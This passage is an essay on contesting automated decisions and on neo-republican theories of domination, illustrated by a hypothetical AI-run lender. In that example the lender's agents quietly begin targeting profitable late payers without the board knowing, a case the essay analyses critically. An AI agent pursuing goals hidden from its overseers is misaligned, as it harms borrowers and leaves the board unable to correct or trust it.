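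All of this assumes that a person is there to intervene and debate, as there usually is in a hospital or a tax office. *Shaping Our Tools*, which concerns professionals who work with machine learning, calls for designs that keep people engaged with a system's output as they use it, and for governance that keeps them critical of it. An AI-run organization has no professional at that point in the work. The lender has a hired reviewer, who can overturn refusals but has no say over the scoring rule, and a board that doesn't follow changes to the rule. The lender could gain human control over contested cases by installing all five features. To gain human control over its rules, it would also have to give someone the authority and time to change them.

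### What Amsterdam's civil servants said

Amsterdam enforces parking with camera cars, which read number plates and check them against a national register. If a driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for a good reason to have stopped, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to object, through a website that shows the photographs. According to Alfrink, the city added the inspector's check and the website only after the cars were in use, when it realized that some drivers had legitimate reasons for stopping. A delivery driver could have told the city this beforehand, which supports the design view. But the city was still able to add a way to object afterwards, so late changes can be useful too.

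Alfrink and colleagues wanted to find out what would stand in the way of a more contestable system. They used speculative design, in which designers depict a plausible future for people to discuss, and made a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish in the street. In the film, the car makes people feel watched, mistakes belongings for rubbish, and becomes less accurate as the city changes. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and agree on what to do. The city then deletes personal data before transmission, has a person check the images, and updates the model regularly.

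The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed them between May and September 2022. They grouped the obstacles the civil servants named into 13 challenges, some of which concerned residents. To contest a system, people have to know that an algorithm was involved, understand roughly what it did, and believe that the city will listen. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods already report more stray rubbish than residents of poorer ones, and get better service as a result. Several civil servants worried that a system that changed in response to complaints would give confident, well-connected people even more influence.

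The city's own organization created other obstacles. Complaints often reached the city, but nobody acted on them. The software for reporting faults to developers accepted reports from staff but not directly from residents, and the city had no way to use residents' feedback to retrain its models. Contracts with suppliers typically ran for three years, during which the city could not impose new requirements. Staff time was also short. One civil servant compared the likely workload with that of freedom of information requests, where the responsible staff were two years behind.

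An AI-run organization might overcome some of these obstacles easily. Agents can read every complaint on the day it arrives and pass it to whichever agent maintains the model. They could also compensate for unequal reporting by searching for similar cases among people who have not complained. But the political obstacle would remain. Nearly all the civil servants thought elected politicians should control how the city uses AI, yet the city did not routinely update its software when a new council changed policy, so a system could go on applying the preferences of politicians who had been voted out.

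From the interviews, the researchers drew a model of five loops through which objections can travel:

- a person appeals against a decision;
- citizens take part in developing the system;
- citizens take part in making the policy behind it;
- developers monitor appeals as a whole for faults in the system;
- policy-makers monitor appeals as a whole for faults in the policy.

Amsterdam focused on the first two. The researchers recommend all five, especially monitoring appeals, because the city may have to change a policy before it can usefully change the software. Their evidence comes only from 17 officials' first reactions to a short film. Ten of the officials worked in innovation and research, and the study included no residents.

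At the lender, the three board members would be the policy-makers. If they read a monthly summary of appeals, they might learn about the rule against irregular earners. But if they ignored the summary, the lender's applicants could not vote them out as Amsterdam's residents can vote out their council.

### Keeping the standard separate from the software

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), a group of American experts in law and computing, turn similar ideas into 17 recommendations for governments in *Challenging the Machine*. They wrote the recommendations after a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. According to a shorter version published under the same title by Lawfare, one participant, whose severe disabilities mean she needs intensive daily help, spoke about the difficulty of challenging Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment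 of need.

The most important recommendation here is that automated criteria must never replace the criteria in the law. If the law grants a treatment when it is a "medical necessity", a program might estimate necessity from age, diagnosis and past hospital stays. A patient must still be able to show that she needs the treatment for a reason the program does not consider. Otherwise the program's three factors become the legal test, although no legislature chose them, and a reviewer who only checks whether the program ran correctly would never notice that the test had changed.

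This lets people challenge a rule from within a single case, because they can compare the rule with a standard outside the software. It works for government benefits, where a statute usually supplies the standard. The lender may have no such standard. If it has promised to lend to people who are likely to repay, the irregular earner can bring ten years of bank statements and argue that the scoring rule fails to measure how likely she is to repay. If its only policy is to lend to people who score above the threshold, she has nothing to compare the rule with. An organization whose agents write its rules could easily end up in that position, so a written standard that the agents cannot edit may help a challenger more than a better explanation of the score.

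Landau and colleagues also want agencies to consider not automating at all, and to build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. Agencies should track the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may mean that the system needs to be redesigned or shut down. The same inputs must give the same output when somebody challenges a decision, and contractors must not be able to withhold information by claiming trade secrets. An off-ramp would be hard to build for the lender because it has no staff left who could handle 100,000 applications a year.

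The recommendations were meant to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Agencies remain free to ignore the recommendations.

### Who designs the channel

An organization usually designs its own complaints channel, so it decides what people can challenge. The lender's appeal form might offer three options: wrong income, wrong address and mistaken identity. The decorator with the wrong figure in her file would find it quick and helpful, but the irregular earner would have no box to tick, and nobody could use it to object to the lender's aim. The lender could still report that it resolves 95% of appeals within a week, because that figure would leave out objections the form doesn't accept.

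Kaminski, quoted in Pursuit, asks whether a company whose interests differ from its users' can provide an adequate process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that organizations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. If so, a well-designed appeal form could leave applicants worse off than no form, because regulators might see it and decide that the lender needs no further attention.

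Some evidence suggests that organizations do resist challenges in this way. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI and identified six kinds of response from the organizations involved, including restricting people's ability to contest, avoiding scrutiny, and making strategic concessions or delaying. The researchers chose prominent, well-documented disputes, so the study does not show how often organizations respond like this in ordinary ones. It does show that people can win without an official channel. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, which decide university places, and protests by Google's employees halted the company's work on Project Maven, a military contract.

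Advocates of contestable design can reply that their proposals already limit the organization's power over the channel for challenges, and that an appeal form with three boxes would not meet their requirements. Under the framework, outside bodies examine the whole system, third parties can request reviews, and the people affected help decide what the system should do. It also warns that a single consultation can become "participation theater". Landau and colleagues would have governments notify the public before adopting a system and write contestability into their contracts with suppliers.

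This answers the charge that contestable design amounts to a complaints form, but someone must be able to impose the design. A city council can impose it on a parking department, and a government can impose it on a contractor that wants to be paid. The lender, however, would decide for itself whether to let outsiders inspect a profitable rule. Voluntary certificates are unlikely to change its decision, since an organization that expects to fail need not apply for one. Unless a law or a regulator compels the board to accept the parts of the design that threaten the lender's profits, the board can adopt the rest and still call the lender contestable.

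## The republican view: contestation as control over power

Suppose the lender's board reads a summary of the year's appeals, feels sorry for people with irregular incomes, and tells the agents to approve the decorator and others like her. No law or regulator required this, and the board could change its mind next month. Neo-republican philosophers think the loan solves only part of her problem, because she still depends on the board's goodwill. On most other views, the loan solves all of it.

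Neo-republicans, who draw on the Roman republic and are unrelated to the US Republican Party, think of freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if the power is never used. The best-known advocate of this idea is Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton. His book *Republicanism* (1997) sets it out and gives contestation a central place.

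### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him spend his days as he likes. The slave still seems unfree, because the master could start interfering tomorrow without asking anyone. Yet he counts as free if freedom is the absence of interference, as in Isaiah Berlin's account of negative liberty. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, adds that the slave will probably try to keep his master happy, so the master controls his behaviour without interfering.

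*Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices. Pettit (2026) explains these terms in *Domination and Subordination*. To interfere is to remove an option, penalize it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. "Arbitrary" means unchecked, so a master with excellent intentions still has arbitrary power. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire people for speaking out about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. They can speak only because the employer permits it.

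Republicans do not object to interference as such, as the *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) points out. A tax interferes with how people spend their money, but it does not dominate them if they control the government that sets it. Republicans can therefore accept powerful institutions, as long as the people who live under them control what those institutions do.

### Whether the lender dominates anyone

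A lender that refuses a stranger takes little from her if twenty others would consider her application, but if it is the only lender in her town, its refusal leaves her unable to borrow. Its power over existing borrowers is clearer. If their contracts let the lender change its fees at a month's notice, the agents could raise late fees for anyone they chose, and a borrower who could not find another loan would have to accept the increase.

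Pettit is most concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society. Today these might include entering contracts and gaining access to material resources. People are secure enough in these liberties if they pass the "eyeball test", meaning that they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

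A borrower might keep quiet about the lender's fees because she thinks its agents read public posts and could raise her costs in retaliation. If they do have that power, she fails the test, even if they would never use it. The test depends on whether a borrower has reason to fear the lender, not on how she feels. A timid borrower with strong legal protection passes, while a cheerful one who has never read her contract may fail without knowing it. Customer satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect domination.

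For Pettit, the law need not guard against trivial penalties, and social norms or the fear of disapproval may be enough to stop the powerful from using some of their powers. Such informal restraints presumably work less well on an AI-run organization. A loan officer who treated a neighbour badly might face disapproval from people they both know, but a lender's AI agents have no such social ties, so the law would have to provide more of the protection.

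Jaarte quotes Pettit's view that the dominating party is always an agent and "cannot just be a system or network or whatever". In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Companies and local councils qualify. The lender seems to qualify too, since it identified late payers as profitable and changed its lending to attract them.

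But Pettit also requires an agent to be aware of its power, and the board does not know about the late payers. It knows, however, that it can change any borrower's terms whenever it likes, which is probably enough to meet his requirement. Jaarte would drop the requirement of an agent in some cases, as would the radical republicans who locate domination in the structure of an economy.

### Influence and direction

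Pettit's remedy for domination by private parties is law. Employment law, for example, limits what an employer can do to its staff, and welfare law keeps people from having to accept bad contracts. But a state strong enough to restrain employers and lenders could dominate people itself. Making and enforcing laws is interference, so the state cannot avoid interfering with people, and they have to control how it does so.

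In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) divides control into influence and direction. The influence must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, which means roughly that each person has a share in it, it does not depend on the government's goodwill, and it makes a real difference. *On the People's Terms* requires that the shares be equal. The influence must also push the government in a direction that people find acceptable.

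Applicants already influence the lender, because its agents learn from repayments and complaints. If the agents use the complaints to write more soothing refusal letters, the applicants have changed what the lender does, but not in the way they wanted. The kind board gives the lender an acceptable direction, but the applicants' influence over that direction depends entirely on the board's goodwill. The applicants don't control the lender in either case.

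### Authors and editors

In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) defines democracy by its goal of giving power to ordinary people, which leaves open how they should get it. Most political scientists define it as choosing rulers through competitive elections. Pettit has argued since his 2000 chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* that people need both elections and ways to contest what the elected government does.

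Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, derives the two requirements from two mistakes a government can make. Both involve public reasons, considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public decisions, even if people weigh them differently. A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, or adopt one that serves only a faction. Elections help with the first mistake, because candidates compete to find policies people want. They are worse at stopping factional policies, since a majority can vote for its own interests and insiders can hide what they do. To stop such policies, individuals and groups must be able to challenge a decision with some prospect of success.

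Pettit compares voters to authors, and people who challenge decisions to newspaper editors. Authorial control is the people's power to shape decisions beforehand, for example by voting, and editorial control is their power to challenge those decisions afterwards. An editor controls an article most obviously by rejecting or changing it, but Pettit identifies two less obvious forms of control. Writers who expect an editor to object will leave things out, and an editor who approves an article unchanged is still responsible for it because she could have stopped it.

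Contestation can control power as well as correct errors if it can make a harmful rule unprofitable. Suppose the rule against irregular earners saves the lender 400,000 a year. If 200 people win individual appeals and each one costs the lender 500, it loses 100,000 and keeps the rule. If a court could instead make it reopen all 4,000 refusals under the rule, at 150 each, the lender would lose 600,000. Agents told to maximize profit would then drop the rule if they put the chance of such an order above two in three. They might never adopt it, and then nobody would need to appeal, so a low number of appeals does not show that people lack control.

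Pettit also compares constitutional limits on government to the guidelines that editors give writers to save themselves work. The limits prevent abuses that people would certainly contest. At the lender, a compulsory hearing on any new exclusion would do the same.

### Arguing with a group

People can only argue with a body that decides for reasons. Pettit uses this point to explain why representatives should make most laws, instead of the public voting directly on each one. His explanation relies on a voting puzzle that could also arise at an organization run by many agents. For example, three of the lender's agents might vote on the decorator's application in the same pattern as the voters in Pettit's example.

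| | Is her income sufficient? | If it is sufficient, should she get the loan? | Should she get the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The lender accepts that the applicant's income is sufficient and that a sufficient income entitles her to the loan, but still refuses her. She has nothing to argue against, because the lender already agrees with both points.

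Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting procedure can rule this out if it has to work for every combination of individually consistent views and treat all voters and questions alike. A group can avoid the problem by giving some questions priority. For example, the lender could settle the first two questions by majority and let those answers determine the third. Pettit thinks a legislature can organize itself to do something like this but a whole electorate cannot. An AI-run organization could do it easily, but only if somebody built it to.

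### What a challenger needs

Aytac's *Digital Domination* (2022), which predates Hamilton's paper of the same title, draws on Pettit's requirements for contestation in *Republicanism*. Decisions must be open to debate, people must have ways to voice objections, and a forum must give those objections a proper hearing. Pettit's 2002 paper lists overlapping preconditions: a stock of public reasons, enough transparency for people to know what the government is doing and why, and enough trust for them to agree on who should judge their challenges.

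The lender does badly on shared reasons. It can defend a refusal by citing the risk of default, which applicants also accept as relevant. But it could not defend its preference for late payers to the borrowers who pay the fees, because its only reason is that these borrowers are profitable. On Pettit's view, that is itself a ground for challenging the preference. But the lender would first have to disclose the preference, and even its board does not know about it.

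Pettit's idea of voice includes demonstrations, the press and campaigning organizations as well as individual appeals. He thinks campaigning organizations probably do more than elected politicians to help ordinary people challenge a government. A consumer group could object to the lender's aim on behalf of the approved borrowers, but Article 22 gives it no way to do this, so it would have to rely on publicity or other laws.

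Both sides must be able to trust the forum. Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues, who found that people's acceptance of a ruling depends more on whether they think the process was impartial than on whether they like the result. The lender's hired reviewer would struggle to earn that trust, and a court or regulator would have a better chance. Protest instead requires confidence that officials will resign or change course once it becomes widely known that they acted for bad reasons, but nothing obliges the lender's board to do either.

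### When losing is just bad luck

People will still lose some challenges even when all these conditions hold, so Pettit uses the "tough-luck test" to distinguish losing an argument from being at someone's mercy. If the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think, whether or not she actually does, that the decision was just bad luck for her and didn't depend on officials' ill will or indifference towards her. The decision can pass the test even if some official did dislike her, provided that a properly working system would have chosen the same site.

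Indifference is enough to fail the test, even though the lender's agents presumably bear the decorator no ill will. Agents that pursue a profit target are indifferent to irregular earners unless someone has told them otherwise. The refusal would be tough luck if a process in which irregular earners had an equal share would also have produced the rule, perhaps because repayment records showed that many of them default, but no such process took place at the lender.

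The kind board fails for a similar reason. It approved the decorator out of sympathy, so if it later refuses her, she may reasonably suspect that it has stopped caring.

### Why editors are not enough

Pettit designed the tough-luck test for a whole system of popular control, which includes elections. He treats contestation as a way to control power only when it is combined with authorial control. An editor can reject a bad article but can't print a good one that nobody has submitted. Similarly, applicants who challenge refusals can get a lender's rule withdrawn, but they can't make the lender offer a new kind of loan based on rent payments.

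Pettit acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp. He cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who describes how reports of abuses in factories and on emigrant ships in Victorian Britain caused public outrage, and how governments responded with new protections. MacDonagh thinks fear of public opinion did more to bring about these changes than the election of reforming politicians. Protest can evidently lead to new rules, but here it was aimed at a government that cared what the public thought of it.

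The lender's applicants cannot vote for its board. Any authorial control they have comes through the legislature they elect, which can decide what lenders may consider and how much they may earn from late fees. If the legislature sets such limits, applicants can challenge the agents' rules for breaking them. Without those limits, applicants can still contest the rules, but they have no say in who writes them.

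The lender's agents choose almost all of their own rules. John Trenchard, an eighteenth-century English radical whom Pettit quotes, called people slaves where their magistrates do this and free where their magistrates "act by Rules prescribed them by the People".

### Platforms and public debate

Aytac applies the theory to social media companies and argues that Pettit's distinction between public domination, by the state, and private domination, by someone such as a spouse or an employer, no longer works. Aytac would classify domination by the choices it threatens rather than by who holds the power. A husband who controls his wife's domestic life dominates her privately. If he can also stop her from exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen, which Aytac calls quasi-public domination.

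On this account, social media companies dominate citizens in two ways. They decide, largely at their own discretion, which political speech to remove. They also use algorithms to control what people see, which can make reasoned argument with opponents harder by showing users mostly views like their own. Because the capacity to silence people is enough for domination, Aytac does not have to show that a company has ever silenced anyone for political reasons. But readers who doubt that feeds much affect how people argue will doubt that companies have the second kind of power.

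The lender mostly has power over people as borrowers, so it would count as a private dominator unless it did something like lower the scores of people who campaigned against it. The argument matters more for an AI-run organization that controls a channel people use to organize and protest. Pettit relies on citizens to make the state restrain private power, and this kind of organization could interfere with the debate in which they would demand that restraint.

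Hamilton also applies the theory to AI and finds domination at two levels. At the individual level, people change their behaviour to suit algorithms they have no power over. For example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that advertisements do not spoil the surprise. At the political level, technology companies can influence elections, and national governments struggle to hold them to account because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

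The ring example is weak by Pettit's standards because unwanted advertisements seem close to the trivial interference that the eyeball test allows. The political example is more serious. As a remedy, Hamilton proposes giving people ways to hold algorithms and their developers accountable. He thinks this is compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's claim that automation can reduce domination under the right conditions.

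### Kolodny's objection

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and similar relationships. He thinks the wrong is subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. He also thinks that non-domination is impossible. Any group of people could in principle band together and interfere with someone, so if the possibility of interference is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated. Giving the people power to check the state would only create another group that could turn on individuals.

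In the 2026 paper, Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. A master who could interfere tomorrow already has power over his slave, while strangers who might one day form a gang do not yet have any. Drivers, for example, follow the rules of the road together to avoid collisions, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists and so do not dominate them as a group. Pettit thinks the people's control over the state is similar. The people can vote and contest decisions through established procedures, but those procedures contain no plan for persecuting a particular citizen.

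This seems right about drivers, who would find it hard to organize an attack. It may be less reassuring about AI agents, which could presumably agree on a plan within seconds. Pettit could still say that the agents do not dominate anyone until they know they can act together, but they might learn that they can before anyone could respond.

The disagreement about subordination matters more for judging AI-run organizations. Kolodny holds that people can be subordinate only to other people, and that ranking someone below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. A state can still involve subordination because officials make its decisions. An AI-run lender has few people whose decisions could place the applicant beneath them. On Kolodny's view, replacing the lender's staff with software might therefore remove much of the problem, while on Pettit's view it would leave the applicant as exposed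 as before.

Pettit also points out that goodwill can end subordination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regretted this power, Nora would no longer be subordinate, but he would still dominate her. Likewise, the kind board dominates the decorator even though she is not subordinate to it. If the decorator has reason to want rights that the board cannot take away, Pettit's theory explains that reason better than Kolodny's.

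### Shapiro's objection

The political scientist Ian Shapiro shares Pettit's concern with domination but doubts that contestatory institutions prevent it. According to LSE's *Book Review Politics Against Domination by Ian Shapiro* (2016), he argues on empirical grounds that judges usually share the values of dominant groups, so courts protect minorities less than people suppose, and that veto powers entrench the status quo. Shapiro prefers competitive elections and majority rule because, despite their faults, they have done more to hold governments to account.

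For example, a regulator might order the lender to stop excluding irregular earners, and the lender might challenge the order in court. Its salaried borrowers might join the case because they fear higher interest rates. Both would be contesting a decision that affects them, and both could probably afford better lawyers than the decorator. If the order had no effect until the court ruled, any delay would keep the old rule in place longer.

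*Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) rejects the related charge that dividing power among many bodies leads to gridlock and inefficiency. The 2002 paper suggests a fuller reply to Shapiro. Contestation includes the press, protest and parliamentary opposition as well as judicial review, and a right to have a challenge heard does not include a right to block the decision. Contestation is also meant to protect minorities that majority rule can neglect. Irregular earners, for example, are a minority of voters, and a party that ignored them could easily win.

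This suggests that the details of a right to contest matter a great deal. A court might let the regulator's order take effect while it hears the lender's challenge, so that the lender gains nothing by delay. But if the court also left the lender's own rules in force while the decorator challenged them, she would have to wait for her loan until she won. A theory of what forums should do cannot establish how they behave, so none of this shows that judges are more sympathetic to minorities than Shapiro thinks.

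## The case that automation itself reduces domination

Shapiro worries that the judges who hear challenges will side with dominant groups. A more radical response is to leave judges and other officials less to decide. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that people are freer and more equal when machines, rather than officials, apply the law to them. They define rule by automation as replacing human discretion with an automated process when a government administers, enforces or adjudicates the law. Examples include a red-light camera that issues fines and a program that decides who gets bail. Their argument concerns power, not accuracy, so it would hold even if the machine made as many mistakes as the official it replaced.

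### The officer's discretion

Republicans value the rule of law because it restrains officials. But somebody has to decide which law covers a situation and what it requires, and citizens depend on that person's judgment wherever the law leaves a choice.

Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". All citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard, everyone can accept the reasons for it, and anyone searched can contest the search. If people also have good grounds to trust the police, Pettit would say that an innocent person who is searched has had tough luck. Sparks and Jayaram disagree because the standard is vague, so whoever hears her complaint will often defer to the officer. They argue that she was still at the officer's mercy, and that for a republican it should not matter whether the officer's will was good or bad.

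A defender of Pettit could blame the deference and ask for courts that examine the officer's reasons properly. Officers who expected such scrutiny would presumably search fewer people. But this scrutiny would also move some discretion from the officer to the judge, and the search would still be over before anyone reviewed it.

Pettit might also say that discretion is unavoidable because, without officials to enforce the law, citizens would dominate one another, which would be worse. Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation now offers an alternative.

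### What a machine lacks

On Pettit's account, a dominator is an agent that can interfere intentionally and at will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone. It also applies its rules the same way every time, and if it is transparent, people can predict the result and plan around it. Nobody needs to flatter it, because it has no moods that could affect its decisions. One of their examples is a program that compares a loan application with a standard of creditworthiness and decides without human help.

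They offer a parallel argument for people who, like Kolodny, care more about hierarchy than power. Kolodny has written favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past", because the living have no continuing relationship with the dead and so cannot be their inferiors. Unlike the dead, a machine could enforce the laws, but it would not be anyone's social superior either.

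Much of this depends on the rules staying the same. The lender's agents adjust the scoring rule every week, so two identical applicants might get different answers if one applies in March and the other in April, and neither could have known beforehand what would count. Even if the agents apply each week's rule without exception, an applicant is as exposed to their choices as she would be to a loan officer's.

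### Whose will the system carries out

Officials might use an automated system as a tool, so that it merely passes on their will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even this would be some improvement. Officials would have to settle their criteria in advance, so they could no longer single people out case by case, and people would know where they stood. But they accept that most republicans would want more, and they argue that a system does not transmit its makers' will if it meets three conditions:

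- the people's representatives, or those to whom they delegate authority, put it in place;
- citizens can contest its decisions;
- it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

Their example of a system that fails is a bank's lending algorithm. Citizens did not choose the bank's managers, customers cannot contest the bank's decisions, and the algorithm uses factors that not everybody could accept, so it encodes only the bankers' interests. The invented lender closely resembles this bank but has a reviewer. The argument for automation therefore does not apply to the lender, though legal limits on its rules and fees could bring it closer to qualifying.

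The lender also differs from the bank in that its agents chose to seek out late payers without the board's knowledge, so changing the board's intentions might not be enough to change the lender's conduct.

Even a system that represents the public may have a drawback. In a speech, the British judge Sales (2025) warned that government automation could increase the state's power over individuals and make it less responsive to their circumstances. Some of that responsiveness depends on the discretion that Sparks and Jayaram want to remove, which allows officers to search people without much reason but also to let them go.

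### Domination without a dominator

Removing the official's will helps only if domination comes from someone's will. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke questions whether it does in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, using the example of a gunman in a park at twilight. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the gunman seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. That definition is too broad. But if he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is no different from interference.

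Gädeke thinks the answer depends on the society around the park. If that society tolerates attacks on women, the mugger dominates the women he has noticed, because he can count on getting away with it. He could overpower the men too, but he does not dominate them, because the authorities would punish him for attacking them. The women remain at a disadvantage after he has gone home, because the same norms still mark them as people others may attack. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, which needs no particular dominator.

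Sparks and Jayaram concede that if Gädeke is right, republicans have no special reason to favour automation. They describe her view as allowing domination without agents, which overstates it slightly. She says that systemic domination is "not agent-less", because it comes from the daily conduct of many people who sustain the norms by following them, although none of them is individually a dominator.

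Irregular earners might be in this position if every lender, landlord and phone company marked them down. The marker need not be as widespread as sex or race. Gädeke allows that a school bully might dominate children who like *Star Wars*, if the other children and the staff at least implicitly accept it. Automating lending would remove the clerks who apply the marker to irregular earners, including any who might have refused.

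Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation still helps if equal status is what matters. An automated system cannot act in bad faith, and its designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can restrict an official. This is a good answer to the complaint that officials bend fair rules, but it does not help when the rule itself ranks people. Their own example of domination through rules is a caste system, and a machine might apply caste rules more faithfully than any official would. Their case therefore depends on the factors being ones everyone can accept, and someone must be able to point out when a system fails to meet that condition.

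Pettit thinks people can complain about injustices of this kind even when nobody has done anything wrong. They can complain to the state, because it can put things right. If every lender refuses someone with an irregular income, that person could therefore still challenge the government, but not the lenders.

### Systems that learn from examples

Sparks and Jayaram picture a system that applies a rule, but many systems learn from past cases instead. *Do Ai Systems have Politics?* describes predictive optimisation, in which machine learning predicts something about a person and an institution bases its decision on the prediction. For example, some students have received grades that a system predicted for them instead of grades for an exam.

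De Zwart's *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, argues that AI prediction systems are a new form of uncontrolled power. Their authority comes from statistical patterns instead of explicit rules. As a result, officials and citizens share no knowledge of the reasons for a decision, political questions start to look technical, and people cannot meaningfully contest decisions in practice.

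That last claim is probably too strong, since the decorator could still point to her repayment record. But she could not have looked up the rule beforehand and planned around it, which is one of the main benefits that Sparks and Jayaram promise. Even if a model is never retrained and always gives the same answer to the same inputs, people may not know what it rewards.

Learning from examples also makes it harder to check that a system uses only acceptable factors. Even if a designer removes irregular income from the inputs, the model might still infer it from the dates of deposits into an applicant's account.

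De Zwart wants public institutions to prefer rule-based systems, especially for high-stakes decisions, and sees promise in research on reducing complex models to simpler rules. But de Zwart cautions that even these may fall short of what democratic legitimacy requires, partly because human behaviour is so unpredictable.

AI agents that work from written instructions fall partly on each side of this distinction. An organization can publish the instructions, which is an advantage over a learned score. But a phrase like "reasonable suspicion" is as vague for an agent as it is for a police officer, and how the agent interprets it depends on its training. Automating the decision would then move the discretion into the software without removing it.

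### Whether the organization itself can dominate

The claim that automated systems have no will is easiest to accept for a traffic camera. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that blaming a machine could make sense if it were a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they call this scenario remote from their present concerns. It is much less remote when an AI runs an organization.

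*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by List, defines an agent much as Pettit does. List's definition does not mention consciousness, and the lender meets it too. List regards companies as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics.

For List, a sufficiently autonomous AI system is also a different agent from whoever built it. Parents shape their children, but they are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. This suggests that Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, which are meant to stop a system from transmitting its makers' will, may not address goals the system has acquired on its own.

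Pettit distinguishes agents that follow ready-made plans from agents that make new ones. A team of lifeguards may have a plan for each of a few emergencies, while the council that employs them has to work out how to reduce dangers nobody has listed. A traffic camera at most follows plans, but the lender's agents made a new plan when they began to look for late payers. Pettit thinks either kind can dominate. Lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

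His requirement that a dominator be aware of its power clearly excludes the camera but may not exclude the lender's agents. If awareness only means representing the option of raising a borrower's fees and being able to act on it, the agents are aware. It is much less certain that they are aware in the sense of having conscious experience. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas also follows Pettit but reaches a very different conclusion from Sparks and Jayaram. Maas argues that even some AI systems that seem innocent dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on such systems.

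Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that people would not be free under even a friendly superintelligent AI. The AI could still interfere in their choices at will, so they would live like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow thinks this would be true even if the AI asked people what they wanted and then did it. He holds that citizens are free under a government only if they could ultimately overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

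Luck objects that the same reasoning applies to God, who on a common philosophical conception is good, extremely powerful and beyond human control. Sparrow's premises would then imply that we should hope God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God does exist must reject one of them. But a republican could accept the comparison and say that people might reasonably give up some freedom for the sake of other goods, though this would still be a loss of freedom.

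The lender is easier to restrain than a superintelligence. It has power over borrowers because courts enforce its contracts and the law lets it change its fees. Gädeke similarly argues that in human society nobody gains lasting power over others unless other people at least tacitly allow it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien too powerful for humans to control. As long as an AI-run organization depends on human institutions in this way, a legislature can limit its power, even if the organization dominates its customers.

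### Appeals that machines decide

Sparks and Jayaram include contestability among their conditions, but they do not require a human to hear the challenge, so an appeal could go to a second automated system. They note that appealing to a person brings human discretion back, which they say may be a reason to automate appeals as well. In their view, automating appeals could complete the rule of law, whereas Sarra saw an automated complaints procedure as a way for a company to evade the right to contest.

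The idea extends to the highest courts. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) uses the rule of law to examine a proposal for AI tools to replace appellate judges rather than just assist them.

An automated forum could handle some challenges very well. It could correct a wrong income within seconds. If a law prohibited lenders from penalizing irregular income, the forum could also overturn every refusal that broke that law. But without such a law, the forum would have to weigh reasons that nobody settled in advance before it could set the lender's rule aside. That would give it the kind of discretion that Sparks and Jayaram distrust in a police officer. They could reply that a machine's discretion is harmless because the machine has no will, but that premise is in doubt for advanced AI.

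Sparks and Jayaram themselves suspect that anyone would feel uneasy about being sentenced to prison by a machine, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They suggest the unease has to do with blame. People can resent an official who treats them badly, and the official can feel that resentment and respond to it. Resentment has no such effect on a machine, and its designer can often say that the outcome was unforeseeable. They are unsure whether a democratic community needs this kind of blame or only the ability to criticize a system.

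Suppose the lender replaces its human reviewer with an appeals agent run by an outside firm. This would breach Article 22, but it might satisfy a republican who accepts automated appeals. The agent reviews 3,000 appeals in an afternoon and reverses every refusal that was wrong by the lender's own standard. Applicants can now contest decisions more easily and perhaps get fairer answers. But no human has read any of their objections. A human reviewer could have noticed that irregular earners kept making the same complaint.

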